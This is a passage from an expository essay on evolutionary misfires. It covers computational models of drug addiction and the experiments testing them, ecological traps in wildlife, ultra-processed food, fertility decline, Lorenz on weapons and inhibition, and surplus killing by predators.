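In the early 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and his team recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys. The neurons fired in a burst when a monkey received an unexpected reward, such as fruit juice. After the monkey had learned that a light predicted the juice, the burst came at the light instead of at the juice. If the expected juice didn't arrive, the neurons paused.

In 1996 Read Montague and colleagues recognized that this pattern matched the reward prediction error, which some reinforcement-learning programs use to adjust their estimates. The error is the difference between what an agent receives and what it expected. Redish explains the idea with a drinks machine. If you pay for one can and get two, the error is positive and you become more willing to use the machine. If you get nothing, the error is negative and you become less willing. If you get the can you paid for,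 the error is zero and you learn nothing, though you enjoy the drink as much as ever.

Let $V$ be the value an agent expects from its present situation, $V_{\text{next}}$ the value of the situation that follows, and $r$ the reward it receives on the way. Leaving out the discount for delay, the error is

$$\delta = r + V_{\text{next}} - V,$$

and the agent then changes $V$ by a fraction $\alpha$ of the error, called the learning rate:

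$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,\delta.$$

Suppose food gives a reward of 1, nothing of value follows it, and the learning rate is 0.1. The first meal produces an error of 1 and raises the value from 0 to 0.1. The second produces an error of 0.9 and raises the value to 0.19. The errors shrink as the value approaches 1, where learning stops.

In effect, the animal follows a heuristic of repeating whatever turned out better than expected. Its cue is the prediction error, which in the ancestral environment normally occurred when something really was better than expected.

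### A value that keeps rising

Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), asked what happens to this rule if a drug raises dopamine directly. He added a term $D$ for the drug's effect and assumed that no amount of learning could cancel it:

$$\delta = \max\,(r + V_{\text{next}} - V + D,\; D).$$

The drug adds $D$ to the ordinary error, and the error never falls below $D$, however much reward the agent has come to expect. Suppose the drug gives a reward of 1, the same as the food, and $D$ is 0.25.

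| Times taken | Value of food | Value of drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 3.12 |

At first the two rewards have similar values. The drug's value passes 1 at the sixteenth use, and after that each use adds 0.025, without limit. After 100 experiences of each, an agent that chose between them in proportion to their values would pick the drug about three times in four, even though the rewards are the same size.

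This depends on the second $D$ in the equation. If the drug only added 0.25 to the error, its value would settle at 1.25 and it would be no more dangerous than a slightly larger meal. Its value grows without limit because the model assumes that learning cannot cancel the drug's contribution, and experiments need to test that assumption.

In Redish's own simulations, $D$ was only 0.025. The simulated agent became more likely to choose the drug as it gained experience, but a large enough alternative reward could still draw it away. It also took less of the drug when the price rose, though the drop was smaller than for natural rewards. Human drug users likewise buy less when drugs cost more, and some give up cocaine when researchers or clinics offer them enough money. The model implies that such payments should work best early, before the drug's value has grown.

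Redish thought it highly unlikely that the drug's value grows without limit, because the brain adapts to repeated doses. He tried a version of the model in which each dose reduces the effect of all rewards, drug and natural, by 1 per cent. The agent would greatly overvalue the drug and value little else. In the example above, the drug's value would level off at about 3, while a reward of 1 would be worth 0.37 after 100 doses.

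In Redish's model, dopamine teaches the animal a value that then guides what it seeks, whereas in Berridge's theory it makes a reward more wanted. In both accounts, a person can keep seeking a drug without enjoying it.

### Testing the model

The model implies that an experienced user should have two bursts of dopamine, one at the cue that predicts the drug and another at the drug itself. Researchers have seen both bursts in rats trained with cocaine, but in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, rather than as two peaks in a single signal, as in the model. *Disordered gambling* describes the evidence from people as more equivocal.

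The results of another experiment, by Marks and colleagues in 2010, did not fit Redish's model. They trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. The model predicts that the remaining lever should gain value, because each dose still brings a surge of dopamine. An animal that instead compares the dose with its expectations should value the lever less.

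The best-known test uses blocking, an effect Leon Kamin discovered in the 1960s. An animal first learns that a tone predicts food. The experimenter then presents the tone and a light together, followed by the same food, and the animal learns little about the light. The tone already predicts the food, so the prediction error that drives learning is close to zero. With a drug, the error should never fall below $D$, so the animal should keep learning about every new cue that accompanies the drug. A smoker would come to associate cigarettes with coffee, a balcony and a friend, even though the packet alone already predicts the nicotine.

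Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, ran this test with cocaine. Their rats showed blocking, as they would have with food. Redish had based his model on cocaine and named the drug in his prediction, so the prediction clearly failed.

Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, argued that cocaine was a poor choice of drug. Cocaine keeps dopamine in place for longer but inhibits the firing of the neurons that release it, whereas nicotine increases the short bursts of firing that seem to carry the prediction error. They gave 134 male rats either food or nicotine. In the blocking groups, one cue accompanied the reward for ten days, then both that cue and a second one accompanied it for four more. In the control groups, the first cue never predicted the reward.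 The rats could then press one lever that switched on the second cue or another that did nothing.

With food, the control rats made 69 per cent of their presses on the lever for the second cue and the blocking group made 59 per cent, so blocking had occurred. With nicotine, the figures were 55 and 57 per cent. Even the control rats had not clearly learned about the second cue with nicotine, so we can't tell from these figures whether blocking occurred.

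Jaffe and colleagues then looked at the seven rats that had responded most to the first nicotine cue. These rats made 91 per cent of their presses for the first cue and 74 per cent for the second, a drop that was not statistically significant. Eight comparable food rats fell from 92 to 66 per cent, a significant drop. Redish's 2021 chapter presents the result as exactly what his model predicted for animals that overvalue the drug. Seven rats are too few to establish that, because a real drop of 17 points could easily miss significance in such a small group.

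Gambling poses a different difficulty for the model, because a gambler takes no drug that could supply $D$. In 2007 Redish and colleagues proposed a separate mechanism for gambling. Their simulated gambler learned from a win that the situation was valuable, but treated a loss as evidence that it had been in some other situation, so the loss did not lower the value of the first. A person who thinks "that machine was due to pay out, I just left too early" is reasoning in much the same way.

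By 2021 Redish had moved from a single explanation of addiction to describing it as a symptom that many different faults can produce, including overvaluing drugs, forming habits too fast, holding false beliefs about consequences and neglecting the future. This account fits the varied evidence better than the 2004 model does, but it is harder to refute, because if one mechanism fails a test, the others could still explain addiction.

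### When something else is on offer

Most addiction experiments give an animal a drug lever and nothing else worth doing. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) gave rats a choice between two levers. One delivered cocaine into a vein, and the other gave 20 seconds' access to water sweetened with saccharin. Each day the rats tried each lever twice and then made eight choices. In all, 94 per cent of the rats preferred the saccharin.

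The researchers tried to reverse the preference. They raised the dose of cocaine sixfold, to half the amount that causes convulsions. They delayed the saccharin by up to 18 seconds, because cocaine takes about six seconds to take effect, and they quadrupled the number of presses required for either reward. The rats still chose saccharin. The researchers also tested 11 rats that had first had access to cocaine for six hours a day over three weeks. These rats' daily intake had risen from about 7 to 26 milligrams. Such escalation is one of the usual signs of addiction, but after ten days of choosing between the two rewards, none of them preferred cocaine.

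Saccharin has no calories, so these rats chose one false signal over another. Lenoir and colleagues suggest that concentrated sugar, which the rats also preferred to cocaine, may be a supernormal stimulus too. The study therefore shows that rats can resist cocaine, but not that ordinary food would be enough to make them do so.

Other ways of measuring value give the opposite ranking. In one common test, a rat must press once for the first dose, twice for the second, four times for the third and so on, and the researcher records when it gives up. Rats often make more presses for cocaine than for saccharin. *Sugar addiction*, a review, also concludes that rats are less motivated to get sucrose than cocaine or heroin. However, *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* (2010), from the same laboratory as the saccharin study, required up to 16 times as many presses for sweet water as for cocaine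 to find the point at which rats chose the two equally often. It concluded that most of the rats valued cocaine less. Redish suggests that the tests engage different decision systems, with long runs of pressing relying on habit and direct choices relying on planning. If so, a rat has no single value for cocaine that guides all its behaviour, and in this respect it is a heuristic bundle.

A companion can also compete with a drug. Marco Venniro and colleagues let rats choose between a drug and time with another rat. According to *What does a dollar mean to you?* (2025), all of them chose company every time, unless the researchers made them wait a long time for it or paired it with punishment. *Dopamine Circuit Mechanisms of Addiction-Like Behaviors* reports that company protected even rats with long experience of cocaine or heroin. But in *Preventive Strength of Dyadic Social Interaction*,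 mice that had learned to prefer a place where they met another mouse switched to a place associated with cocaine after four 15-minute sessions with the drug.

Routtenberg and Lindy's rats could also choose food instead of electrical brain stimulation, and some starved anyway. This may be because the stimulation is a stronger reward than any drug, or because the sessions were short. A minority of rats choose cocaine even when saccharin is available, and these rats also tend to accept electric shocks to get cocaine. Findings about most rats may therefore be a poor guide to the few that most resemble addicted people.

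The best-known human evidence comes from American soldiers in Vietnam, where heroin was cheap and easy to find. *Beyond America's War on Drugs* describes a survey that the sociologist Lee Robins began in 1971, amid fears that thousands of men would come home addicted. About 45 per cent of those surveyed had used opium or heroin in Vietnam. In a follow-up, Robins and her colleagues found that of the men who had been addicted there, about half used heroin again after their return, but only about one in eight became addicted again within three years.

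If drugs had permanently corrupted the men's learning, there should have been far more relapse. The men had gone back to places with fewer cues for the drug, higher prices and other things to do. This resembles the change for Lenoir's rats when the second lever began to work. But soldiers are not typical drug users. Many had probably started because of the war, and someone who becomes addicted at home has to recover among the same streets, friends and dealers.

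### How people recover

Surveys of the general population also find that most people recover. Heyman (2013), in *Addiction and Choice*, uses interviews with more than 42,000 Americans, some of whom had been dependent on a drug at some point. Each year, roughly the same proportion of those still addicted quit. If a tenth quit each year, for example, 35 per cent would still be addicted after ten years and 12 per cent after twenty.

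A constant rate of quitting is hard to reconcile with a model in which each dose makes the drug more valuable, because people should then become less likely to quit the longer they have used it. However, the survey relied on people's memories and could not include anyone whose addiction had killed them.

Studies that follow the same people for years find that heroin use falls and then levels off. In *Patterns and Predictors of Heroin Use, Remission, and Psychiatric Health*, an Australian study, 98.7 per cent of participants had used heroin in the month before the study began, compared with 24.4 per cent in the month before a follow-up 18 to 20 years later. Nearly all of the fall was in the first 11 years. In *Changes in opiate and stimulant use through 10 years*, which followed patients from the start of treatment, heroin use fell from 62 to 30 per cent in the first year and to 16 per cent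 by the tenth. Most people in both studies stopped, but a substantial minority of the Australian group changed little over another decade.

It is hard to tell how much treatment contributed. The Australian participants who had entered residential rehabilitation were more likely to be off heroin, but heroin use had no clear association with the number of treatments or the time spent on substitutes such as methadone. People with more severe addictions may need more treatment, which could hide any benefit.

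The animal experiments suggest offering something better than the drug, as an established treatment called contingency management does by giving patients vouchers or money for drug-free tests. *What does a dollar mean to you?* hypothesizes that adding rewards that matter to the particular patient, such as social contact, would help. *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* (2026) provides more direct evidence from rats that gave themselves cocaine or heroin for ten days, then went without it for at least two weeks. The researchers report that contact with young rats suppressed the return to drug seeking, and they trace the effect to competing groups of dopamine neurons.

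Another approach is to make the future more vivid. People and other animals value a reward less the longer they must wait for it, and the decline is steepest at the start. A common formula divides the reward by $1 + kd$, where $d$ is the delay and $k$ measures impatience. If $k = 1$ per day, a reward of 100 in five days is worth only 17 now, so a person offered 50 immediately takes the 50. Ten days earlier, the two rewards were worth 6.3 and 4.5, and the person preferred to wait. The same reversal can lead someone to resolve every morning to stop smoking and still light a cigarette every evening. People with addictions tend to discount especially steeply. Redish cites trials in which patients practised imagining specific future events. This made them more willing to wait and reduced their drug use, though it is unclear whether the first change caused the second.

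### Misfire, habit or choice

Heyman takes the high rate of recovery as evidence that addiction is a choice. *Dopamine and the Neural "Now"*, Lewis's (2011) review of Heyman's book, contrasts this with the view that addiction is a disease. But an agent can choose freely and still misjudge what its options are worth. Redish's simulated user weighs prices and alternatives at every step, yet takes too much of the drug because taking it has distorted the user's estimate of its value. Evidence that users respond to prices or vouchers therefore rules out an irresistible compulsion, but doesn't show whether their choices result from a misfire.

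Habit explains another part of addiction. Researchers can detect a habit by making the reward unpleasant. If a rat presses a lever because it expects cheese, it will stop once eating cheese has made it ill. After long training, rats often keep pressing anyway. Several drugs seem to speed up this shift to habit, which would help explain why people sometimes take a drug they no longer want. Habit cannot explain why someone robs a shop to pay for heroin, because robbery takes planning and the person may never have done it before.

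Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction Between Choice and Compulsion*, look for a position between treating addiction as a choice and treating it as a compulsion. People have little direct control over their dopamine system, but they may still control how far it influences what they do. Holton and Berridge compare this with perception, where people can decide how to respond to what they see even though they can't decide how it looks to them. On this view an addicted person can resist a craving, though doing so may be very hard.

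The evidence for a misfire is strongest for the initial effect of drugs, which act directly on signals that evolved to track benefits. This holds even if Redish was wrong to think that learning can never cancel that effect. What happens next depends heavily on the surroundings. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* (Manu, 2025) calls for models that take more account of context, and the veterans' experience supports this. Most of them stopped being addicted to heroin when they went home, although their history of use had not changed. Most drug users, unlike turtle hatchlings that mistake the lights behind the beach for the sea, get a second chance to learn, provided that something else worth having is within reach.

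## Animals and people in changed environments, from the 1970s

Experimenters made the giant eggs and the cocaine levers deliberately, but people also produce misleading cues by accident when they light beaches, surface roads or clear forests. Ecologists have studied the effects on wild animals since the 1970s. An early case involved ducks that nested among gulls on islands in Miquelon Lake, Alberta. Dwernychuk and Boag (1972) followed them for three years and asked in the title of their paper whether the ducks were in "an ecological trap". The gulls kept other egg-eating birds away, and the researchers estimated that hatching success would have exceeded 90 per cent if nobody had trapped and handled the ducks. But many ducklings died in their first week. Survival fell as the number of gulls rose, reaching zero as the colony neared 500 pairs.

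In *Ecological and evolutionary traps* (2002), Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman treated such cases as part of a wider problem. In an ecological trap, an animal settles in poor habitat because it follows a cue that used to indicate good habitat. An evolutionary trap can involve any decision, such as what to eat or whom to mate with. In both, the cue no longer predicts the outcome it once did because of a sudden change in the environment. A population can die out if it falls below a critical size before it adapts.

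### How a trap forms

An ecological trap can form because a cue becomes more attractive or because the habitat it signals gets worse. Robertson and Hutto (2006), in *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*, illustrate this with imaginary birds. One kind judges a habitat by its shrub density, and another by its fresh green leaves, which normally mean plenty of insects later in the season.

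| What people do to a habitat | Attractiveness | Quality | What the birds prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant shrubs until a poor area looks like a good one | Rises to normal | Stays low | Neither |
| Plant shrubs more densely than they ever grow naturally | Rises above normal | Stays low | The poor area |
| Kill the insects without changing the leaves | Stays the same | Falls | Neither |
| Kill the insects with a spray that makes the leaves glisten | Rises above normal | Falls | The sprayed area |

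Robertson and Hutto call a trap severe if the animals prefer the worse option, and an equal-preference trap if they cannot tell the two apart. Severe traps do more damage because they draw animals out of good habitat. Suppose 100 pairs of birds could all nest in a good wood and raise three young each, but a poor wood is also available, where each pair raises only one. If the birds cannot tell the woods apart and half settle in each, they raise 200 young instead of 300. If they prefer the poor wood and 90 pairs settle there, they raise 120.

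Bruce Robertson, Jennifer Rehage and Andrew Sih reviewed 445 studies of evolutionary traps in 2013. Zimmer (2013) reports in *Freeing Animals From Our Evolutionary Traps* that 86 per cent of the severe traps combined danger with a heightened attraction. This suggests that supernormal stimuli matter outside the laboratory too, because a severe trap can also form without an exaggerated cue, if the best habitat becomes the worst but looks the same. The reviewers expect animals to be fooled by a new object more often if it resembles a cue that was very reliable in the past, or one that was harmful to ignore. Introduced species were the most common source of traps, followed by farming and forestry.

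### Showing that an animal is in a trap

To establish a trap, researchers have to measure survival or reproduction under two options and show that animals do worse with one but like it at least as much as the other. Counting the animals in each place does not establish a preference, because dominant individuals may take the best places and crowd the others into poor ones. Robertson and Hutto applied these tests to 45 papers that reported a trap or that other researchers had cited as reporting one. Eight had a reasonable measure of preference, and only five passed every test. The study of the Alberta ducks failed because it did not measure whether the ducks preferred to nest near gulls.

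By 2019, Robertson and Blumstein had found good evidence of traps for 100 species whose conservation status was known (*How to disarm an evolutionary trap*). Of these, 53 per cent were threatened, compared with 12 per cent of all birds and 41 per cent of amphibians. Traps may have endangered these species, but biologists also pay more attention to rare animals, which would produce the same pattern. Most of the evidence that traps can destroy whole populations comes from simulations.

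The most famous case, a beetle that tries to mate with beer bottles, is less well supported than some others. Female jewel beetles in Western Australia are large, golden brown and covered in small bumps. In the early 1980s, drivers there threw short beer bottles from their cars, and the lower parts of the bottles shared these features. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) describes how the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz put four of these bottles on open ground. Two attracted beetles within half an hour. In all, six males mounted the bottles, and none left until the researchers removed it. Another male held on to its bottle while ants bit its genitals.

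This shows a strong attraction, but a test with four bottles cannot show how many matings the males missed. KUNC reports that the bottles were affecting the beetle population and that brewers removed the bumps to protect the beetles. However, most of the bush had no bottles, and a manager in the state's parks department called the brewers' motive a rumour. The bumps did disappear, and the males largely lost interest in bottles. In 2015, rangers putting up road signs saw dozens of males trying to mate with fluorescent orange safety equipment.

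The evidence about mayflies is stronger. Light reflected from water vibrates mainly horizontally, and mayflies use this polarized light to find somewhere to lay their eggs. Dry asphalt polarizes light in the same way, sometimes more strongly than a stream does. Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads*, described roads near mountain streams as "mayfly traps". At sunset the insects swarmed and mated above the asphalt, and the females laid their eggs on it. They did the same on shiny black plastic sheets. Field experiments confirmed that mayflies prefer these surfaces, although no egg can hatch on a road. Mayflies that swarm around lit bridges can also leave enough bodies to make the road slippery and dangerous for drivers.

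Indigo buntings, small North American songbirds, nest in shrubs at the edges of woods. *The effects of patch shape on indigo buntings* (Weldon and Haddad, 2005) tested whether extra edge could lure them into danger. The study used eight experimental landscapes in a South Carolina pine forest, each with clearings of about 1.4 hectares. Some clearings were rectangular, and others had projecting wings that gave them 50 per cent more edge for the same area.

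In the master's thesis behind the article, Weldon's *The effects of patch shape and connectivity on nest site selection* (2004), similar numbers of buntings settled in both kinds of clearing, so a count alone would have missed any preference. But older males, which can displace younger ones from the territories they want, made up a larger share of the males in the winged clearings. Of the 19 males that Weldon ringed in the winged clearings, 53 per cent returned the next year, compared with 28 per cent of the 18 ringed in the rectangular ones. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

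Weldon found 106 bunting nests over two breeding seasons. Predators, probably mostly snakes, caused 84 per cent of the failures, and nests closest to an edge had the most predation. Females in the rectangular clearings raised over 52 per cent more fledglings than those in the winged ones. The two kinds of clearing had similar vegetation, and the winged ones offered no more food. Weldon suggests males liked the corners where the wings began, which they used as singing perches. The study did not follow the birds beyond the breeding season, so the winged clearings could have had a later benefit, but it would have to be large to make up for the lost young.

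### Escape by learning or selection

A bunting that loses a nest could move elsewhere the next year, as some other birds do. Weldon thinks buntings seldom needed to, because fires and storms kept creating new clearings in their ancestral environment. Those clearings may have held few predators, so the look of the vegetation was a better guide to nest sites than one season's losses. Mayflies cannot learn from the mistake, because they die soon after laying their eggs. *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* notes that some traps give an animal only one chance in its life to respond, and that natural selection is often too slow to help.

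*Introduced species as evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Sherman and colleagues, 2005) discusses how native animals can adjust to introduced species by learning or by evolving. Australian predators have done both with the cane toad, a poisonous species from the Americas. Northern quolls, which are cat-sized marsupials, often die after attacking their first toad. Researchers fed some captive quolls small dead toads containing a chemical that caused nausea, so the quolls could learn from their first toad without dying. These quolls survived longer in the wild than untrained ones. Red-bellied black snakes seem to have evolved instead. In 2006 Ben Phillips and Richard Shine reported that snakes from places with toads were less willing to eat them, and more resistant to the poison, than snakes from places without. They found no sign that individual snakes had learned to avoid toads.

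How animals acquire a preference also affects how long a trap lasts. *Trapped by habitat choice* compares genetic preferences with preferences that young animals pick up from the place where they grow up. Genetic preferences change slowly, so the trap can be very stable. When preferences are picked up early in life, a few animals that settle in the better habitat by mistake can start the population's escape from the trap, because they have more offspring there and those offspring will prefer the same habitat.

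Selection can also lead a population into a trap. In a Nevada meadow, the caterpillars of Edith's checkerspot butterfly survived better on a European plantain that had arrived with cattle ranching than on their native food plant. The butterflies evolved to prefer the plantain. When the ranchers removed their cattle, the grass grew tall and shaded the plantain, the caterpillars were too cold to survive, and the population died out. Michael Singer and Camille Parmesan, who had followed the butterflies for decades, reported the extinction in 2018.

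People can often disable a trap by changing the cue. Aquatic insects lay eggs on solar panels, which polarize light as water does. Robertson and Blumstein cite an experiment in which a grid of white lines on the panels removed the attraction. On bridges, lamps placed near the water keep mayflies away from the road above. These remedies require someone outside the trap who understands what the animal is responding to. People who overeat have to find such remedies for themselves, and they have to compete with companies that profit from selling them food.

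### Ultra-processed food

Researchers mostly use the word "trap" for animals and "mismatch" for people. *Evolution of the polycrisis* suggests that this split in terms may have discouraged them from asking which cues keep people in a harmful situation. The usual human example is a taste for sugar and fat, and researchers can use controlled feeding trials to examine what people are responding to.

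The best-known study is *Ultra-Processed Diets Cause Excess Calorie Intake and Weight Gain* (2019), by Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health. Ultra-processed foods are industrial products such as packaged snacks, soft drinks and many ready meals, made largely from refined ingredients and additives. Twenty adults lived in a hospital ward for four weeks. They ate an ultra-processed diet for two weeks and a minimally processed one for the other two, in random order. Both diets offered the same total calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and people could eat as much or as little as they liked.

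Participants ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the other diet. They gained 0.9 kilograms in two weeks on the first and lost 0.9 kilograms on the second. They did not rate the ultra-processed meals as significantly more pleasant, but they ate them faster, and the solid food in those meals contained more calories per gram.

These results may reflect a trap in which a cue stays the same but the option it signals changes, as when foresters kill the insects and leave the leaves green. If people stop eating partly because of how long they have chewed and how full their stomachs feel, softer and denser food gives them more calories before they stop. The results do not fit the simplest comparison with the giant egg, in which people overeat because the food tastes better than anything their ancestors ate. The trial could not show whether people prefer ultra-processed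 food, because nobody in it chose between the diets.

Later trials support part of this explanation. In 2024 Shoko Hamano and colleagues in Tokyo gave nine overweight men each diet for a week. The men ate about 810 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet, gained 1.1 kilograms more, and chewed less for each calorie. In a longer trial, published in 2025, Samuel Dicken and colleagues in London gave 55 adults each diet at home for eight weeks. Both diets followed official healthy-eating guidelines, and people lost about 2 per cent of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1 per cent on the ultra-processed one. Processing therefore seems to make overeating more likely, but people do not always gain weight on ultra-processed food.

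None of these trials measured fitness. Much of the damage from obesity comes after people have had their children, so obesity may lower fitness much less than it lowers wellbeing. The case that modern food is an evolutionary trap remains incomplete by the standard Robertson and Hutto set for birds.

### Contraception and family size

Small families are almost the reverse case, since they lowered fitness in the Uppsala study but largely benefited the people in them. The world average has fallen from about 5 births per woman in the early 1960s to between 2 and 2.5 today.

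The separation of sex from reproduction seems to explain only part of the fall in births. From 1977, health workers in Matlab, a rural district of Bangladesh, visited homes in about half of 141 villages, offering contraceptives and care for mothers and children. By 1996, women in these villages were having about 15 per cent fewer children than women in the comparison villages, so access clearly mattered. But fertility also fell steeply in the comparison villages, and it should have fallen mainly where contraceptives became available if they were the whole explanation.

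History also suggests that contraceptives are only part of the explanation. Birth rates in France began to fall in the late eighteenth century, and in most of western Europe they had fallen a long way by the 1930s, decades before the pill. Couples married late, abstained from sex or used withdrawal. The economist Lant Pritchett estimated in 1994 that differences in how many children women wanted accounted for about 90 per cent of the differences in fertility between countries. Critics replied that access to contraception can change how many children people want.

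Many people therefore have few children because they want few. This still fits an evolutionary explanation, though a less simple one. People did not evolve a strong desire for many descendants, so those who could choose often put other desires first, such as comfort, status and giving each child a good start. If the wish for children is partly heritable, selection should now be strengthening it, but this would take many generations.

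### Modern products as supernormal stimuli

Deirdre Barrett, a psychologist at Harvard Medical School, applied Tinbergen's idea to modern life in her book *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010). She argues that junk food, pornography, television and video games exaggerate cues that people evolved to respond to, and that an instinct for defending territory makes modern war more likely. Television, for instance, provides a steady supply of friendly faces and lively talk but no actual company. Barrett thinks that people, unlike a bird sitting on a plaster egg, can notice what is happening and stop.

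Her comparison works best for cues we can measure. Ice cream, which writers on AI later argued over, is sweeter and richer than almost anything in the ancestral environment. Nobody has made measurements for television or war like those Baerends made with gulls. People may watch television for the same reasons they listen to a good storyteller, which need not be a misfire.

A more general objection is that evolutionary explanations are easy to invent. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained in 1979 that when one story about an adaptation failed, biologists replaced it with another. Obesity has several such explanations. In 1962 the geneticist James Neel proposed that famines had favoured people who stored fat efficiently. John Speakman later argued that famines killed too few people of reproductive age to have this effect. He suggested instead that our ancestors once needed to stay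 lean to escape predators, and that genes for fatness spread by chance after the danger passed. Both explanations fit the fact that many people are now overweight, so we can't use that fact to choose between them.

*The evolution of personality disorders*, a review, mentions the idea that restlessness and wandering attention may have been useful in hostile surroundings and became a disorder only when school became compulsory. This idea is even harder to test, because there is very little evidence of how restless people fared in past societies.

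Critics also point out that there was no single ancestral way of life. By 10,000 years ago people lived in deserts, forests and the Arctic, on very different diets, though Barrett writes of instincts suited to the savannah of that time. People also continued to evolve. The ability to digest milk as an adult, for example, spread in several populations after people began to keep cattle. These objections count more against popular accounts of a lost natural life than against Tooby and Cosmides, whose statistical composite allows for variation. Anyone who proposes a mismatch therefore has to say which past condition mattered and how common it was.

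Much of what is new serves people well, so an unfamiliar environment is not harmful in itself. A reviewer in the *Wall Street Journal* called Barrett's book timely but complained that she did not weigh the harms of supernormal stimuli against their often substantial benefits. Average life expectancy worldwide has risen from about 46 years in 1950 to 73 today, while people's surroundings have become less and less like those in which humans evolved.

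In *Why evolutionary mismatches are ubiquitous while evolutionary matches are rare*, Yong and Kanazawa (2025) ask why technology designed to meet people's needs so often causes mismatches. They argue that long reliance on technology produces an oversupply of solutions and stimulates some evolved tendencies too much and others too little. People then invent remedies, which bring problems of their own. For example, cheap food and labour-saving machines created a demand for diet drinks, gyms and weight-loss drugs.

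Matches may seem rare partly because of what researchers choose to write about, since a technology that works needs no evolutionary explanation. Spectacles, for example, give short-sighted people the clear distance vision that most of their ancestors probably had. But this example also partly supports Yong and Kanazawa, because short sight has become much more common as children spend more time indoors.

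## Who is harmed when evolved behaviour misfires

Turtle hatchlings that crawl towards a hotel and people who overeat mostly harm themselves. Konrad Lorenz worried about a misfire that harms others. In *On Aggression* (1963), he argued that people have an inborn reluctance to kill one another, and that modern weapons stop it from working.

### Weapons that hide the victim

Lorenz thought that animals that can easily kill their own kind, such as wolves, had evolved strong inhibitions against doing so, which the loser of a fight can trigger with a submissive posture. Doves have little need for such inhibitions, because in the wild the loser flies away before it is badly hurt. Lorenz once left two doves together in a cage and returned to find that one had torn much of the skin off the other's back. The loser could not escape, and nothing it did made the winner stop.

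Lorenz thought people were more like doves than wolves. Killing an adult with bare hands takes long enough for the victim to scream, plead or give in, so our ancestors could manage with weak inhibitions that respond to these cues. An axe shortens the time, and a bomber crew sees and hears nothing of its victims. Lorenz remarked that good-natured men who would not smack a naughty child had dropped firebombs on sleeping cities. The behaviour misfires here because the cue that should stop it is missing, not because a cue is too strong, as with gulls and giant eggs.

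Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s support the idea that people are more willing to hurt someone at a distance. Milgram told volunteers to give a man electric shocks whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The shocks were fake, but the volunteers did not know this. When the man was in another room and they could only hear him pound on the wall, 65 per cent continued to the highest voltage. The share fell to 40 per cent when he was in the same room, and to 30 per cent when they had to force his hand onto a metal plate.

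The evidence from war is less clear. S. L. A. Marshall, a US Army historian, claimed that no more than about a quarter of American infantrymen in the Second World War fired their weapons in a typical battle, and later writers took this as proof of an inborn resistance to killing. In 1988 the historian Roger Spiller reported that he had found no sign that Marshall had collected such statistics. In Rwanda in 1994, killers murdered at least half a million people, many of them neighbours, often with machetes and clubs. Propaganda, fear and orders can evidently overcome whatever inhibition people have against killing at close range.

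Biologists also objected to Lorenz's account of how inhibitions evolve. He wrote that restraint helps preserve the species, but as Richard Dawkins pointed out in 1976, selection does not generally favour behaviour for that reason. A wolf that spares a beaten rival must gain something itself, perhaps by avoiding injury from a desperate opponent. Animals also turned out to kill their own kind more often than Lorenz supposed. Male lions that take over a pride often kill the cubs, and in the 1970s chimpanzees in Tanzania hunted down the members of a neighbouring group.

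Few people today defend Lorenz's further claim that aggression builds up until something releases it, but the argument about weapons does not depend on that claim. A more serious problem for the argument is that most killing in war is planned. The primatologist Richard Wrangham distinguishes reactive aggression, such as losing one's temper, from deliberate, proactive aggression. He thinks people are unusually restrained in the first and very capable of the second. Distance may explain why a bomber crew feels so little reluctance, but not the government's decision to send them.

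### Predators that kill too much

In 1972 Hans Kruuk, a Dutch zoologist who had studied under Tinbergen, described another failure to stop, which he called surplus killing. Stuart's *The incidence of surplus killing by Panthera pardus and Felis caracal* quotes his definition, in which a predator kills prey and neither it, its offspring nor any other member of its group eats any of the carcass. In one of Kruuk's examples, spotted hyenas in the Serengeti killed 82 gazelles and badly injured 27 more on a single dark, stormy night. In another, foxes killed large numbers of gulls in an English colony on nights so dark that the birds stayed on the ground.

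Kruuk thought that a full stomach stops a carnivore from searching for prey but does not stop it from killing prey already within reach. Normally this makes little difference, because prey runs away and a predator that is not hungry does not chase it. On the nights he described, the prey stayed put, and the predator had no limit of its own on how much it killed, because the prey's escape had always limited the killing.

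Snow can have the same effect as darkness. The International Wolf Center's *What is surplus killing, and why do wolves do it?* describes two wolves in Sweden that killed 40 reindeer in two weeks, eight of them during one night of heavy snowfall. Most of the reindeer had not tried to escape. Prey may also lack suitable defences. In *Surplus killing by introduced predators in Australia*, Short, Kinnear and Robley (2002) collected cases of surplus killing of native mammals and birds by foxes, which Europeans brought to the continent, and asked whether the native species' defences against foxes were ineffective. If so, the prey's behaviour had misfired as well as the predator's.

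Surplus killing may not harm the predator. Wildlife Online's *Does surplus killing represent a waste of energy for foxes?* explains it as a response to unpredictable food, which wastes energy only if something prevents the fox from coming back for the carcasses. A fox in a henhouse may therefore be following a good rule, even though a farmer clears away the dead hens before it can return. The hens die whether or not the rule is good for the fox. Surplus killing can do the predator much more harm when people retaliate. After a pack of nine wolves killed 70 sheep on an Idaho farm in one night, federal agents killed the whole pack.

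### Parents that feed a cuckoo

A bird that raises a cuckoo harms its own young. The common cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of smaller birds, such as reed warblers. Soon after hatching, the cuckoo chick pushes the other eggs and chicks out of the nest, and the warblers then feed it until it is several times their size.

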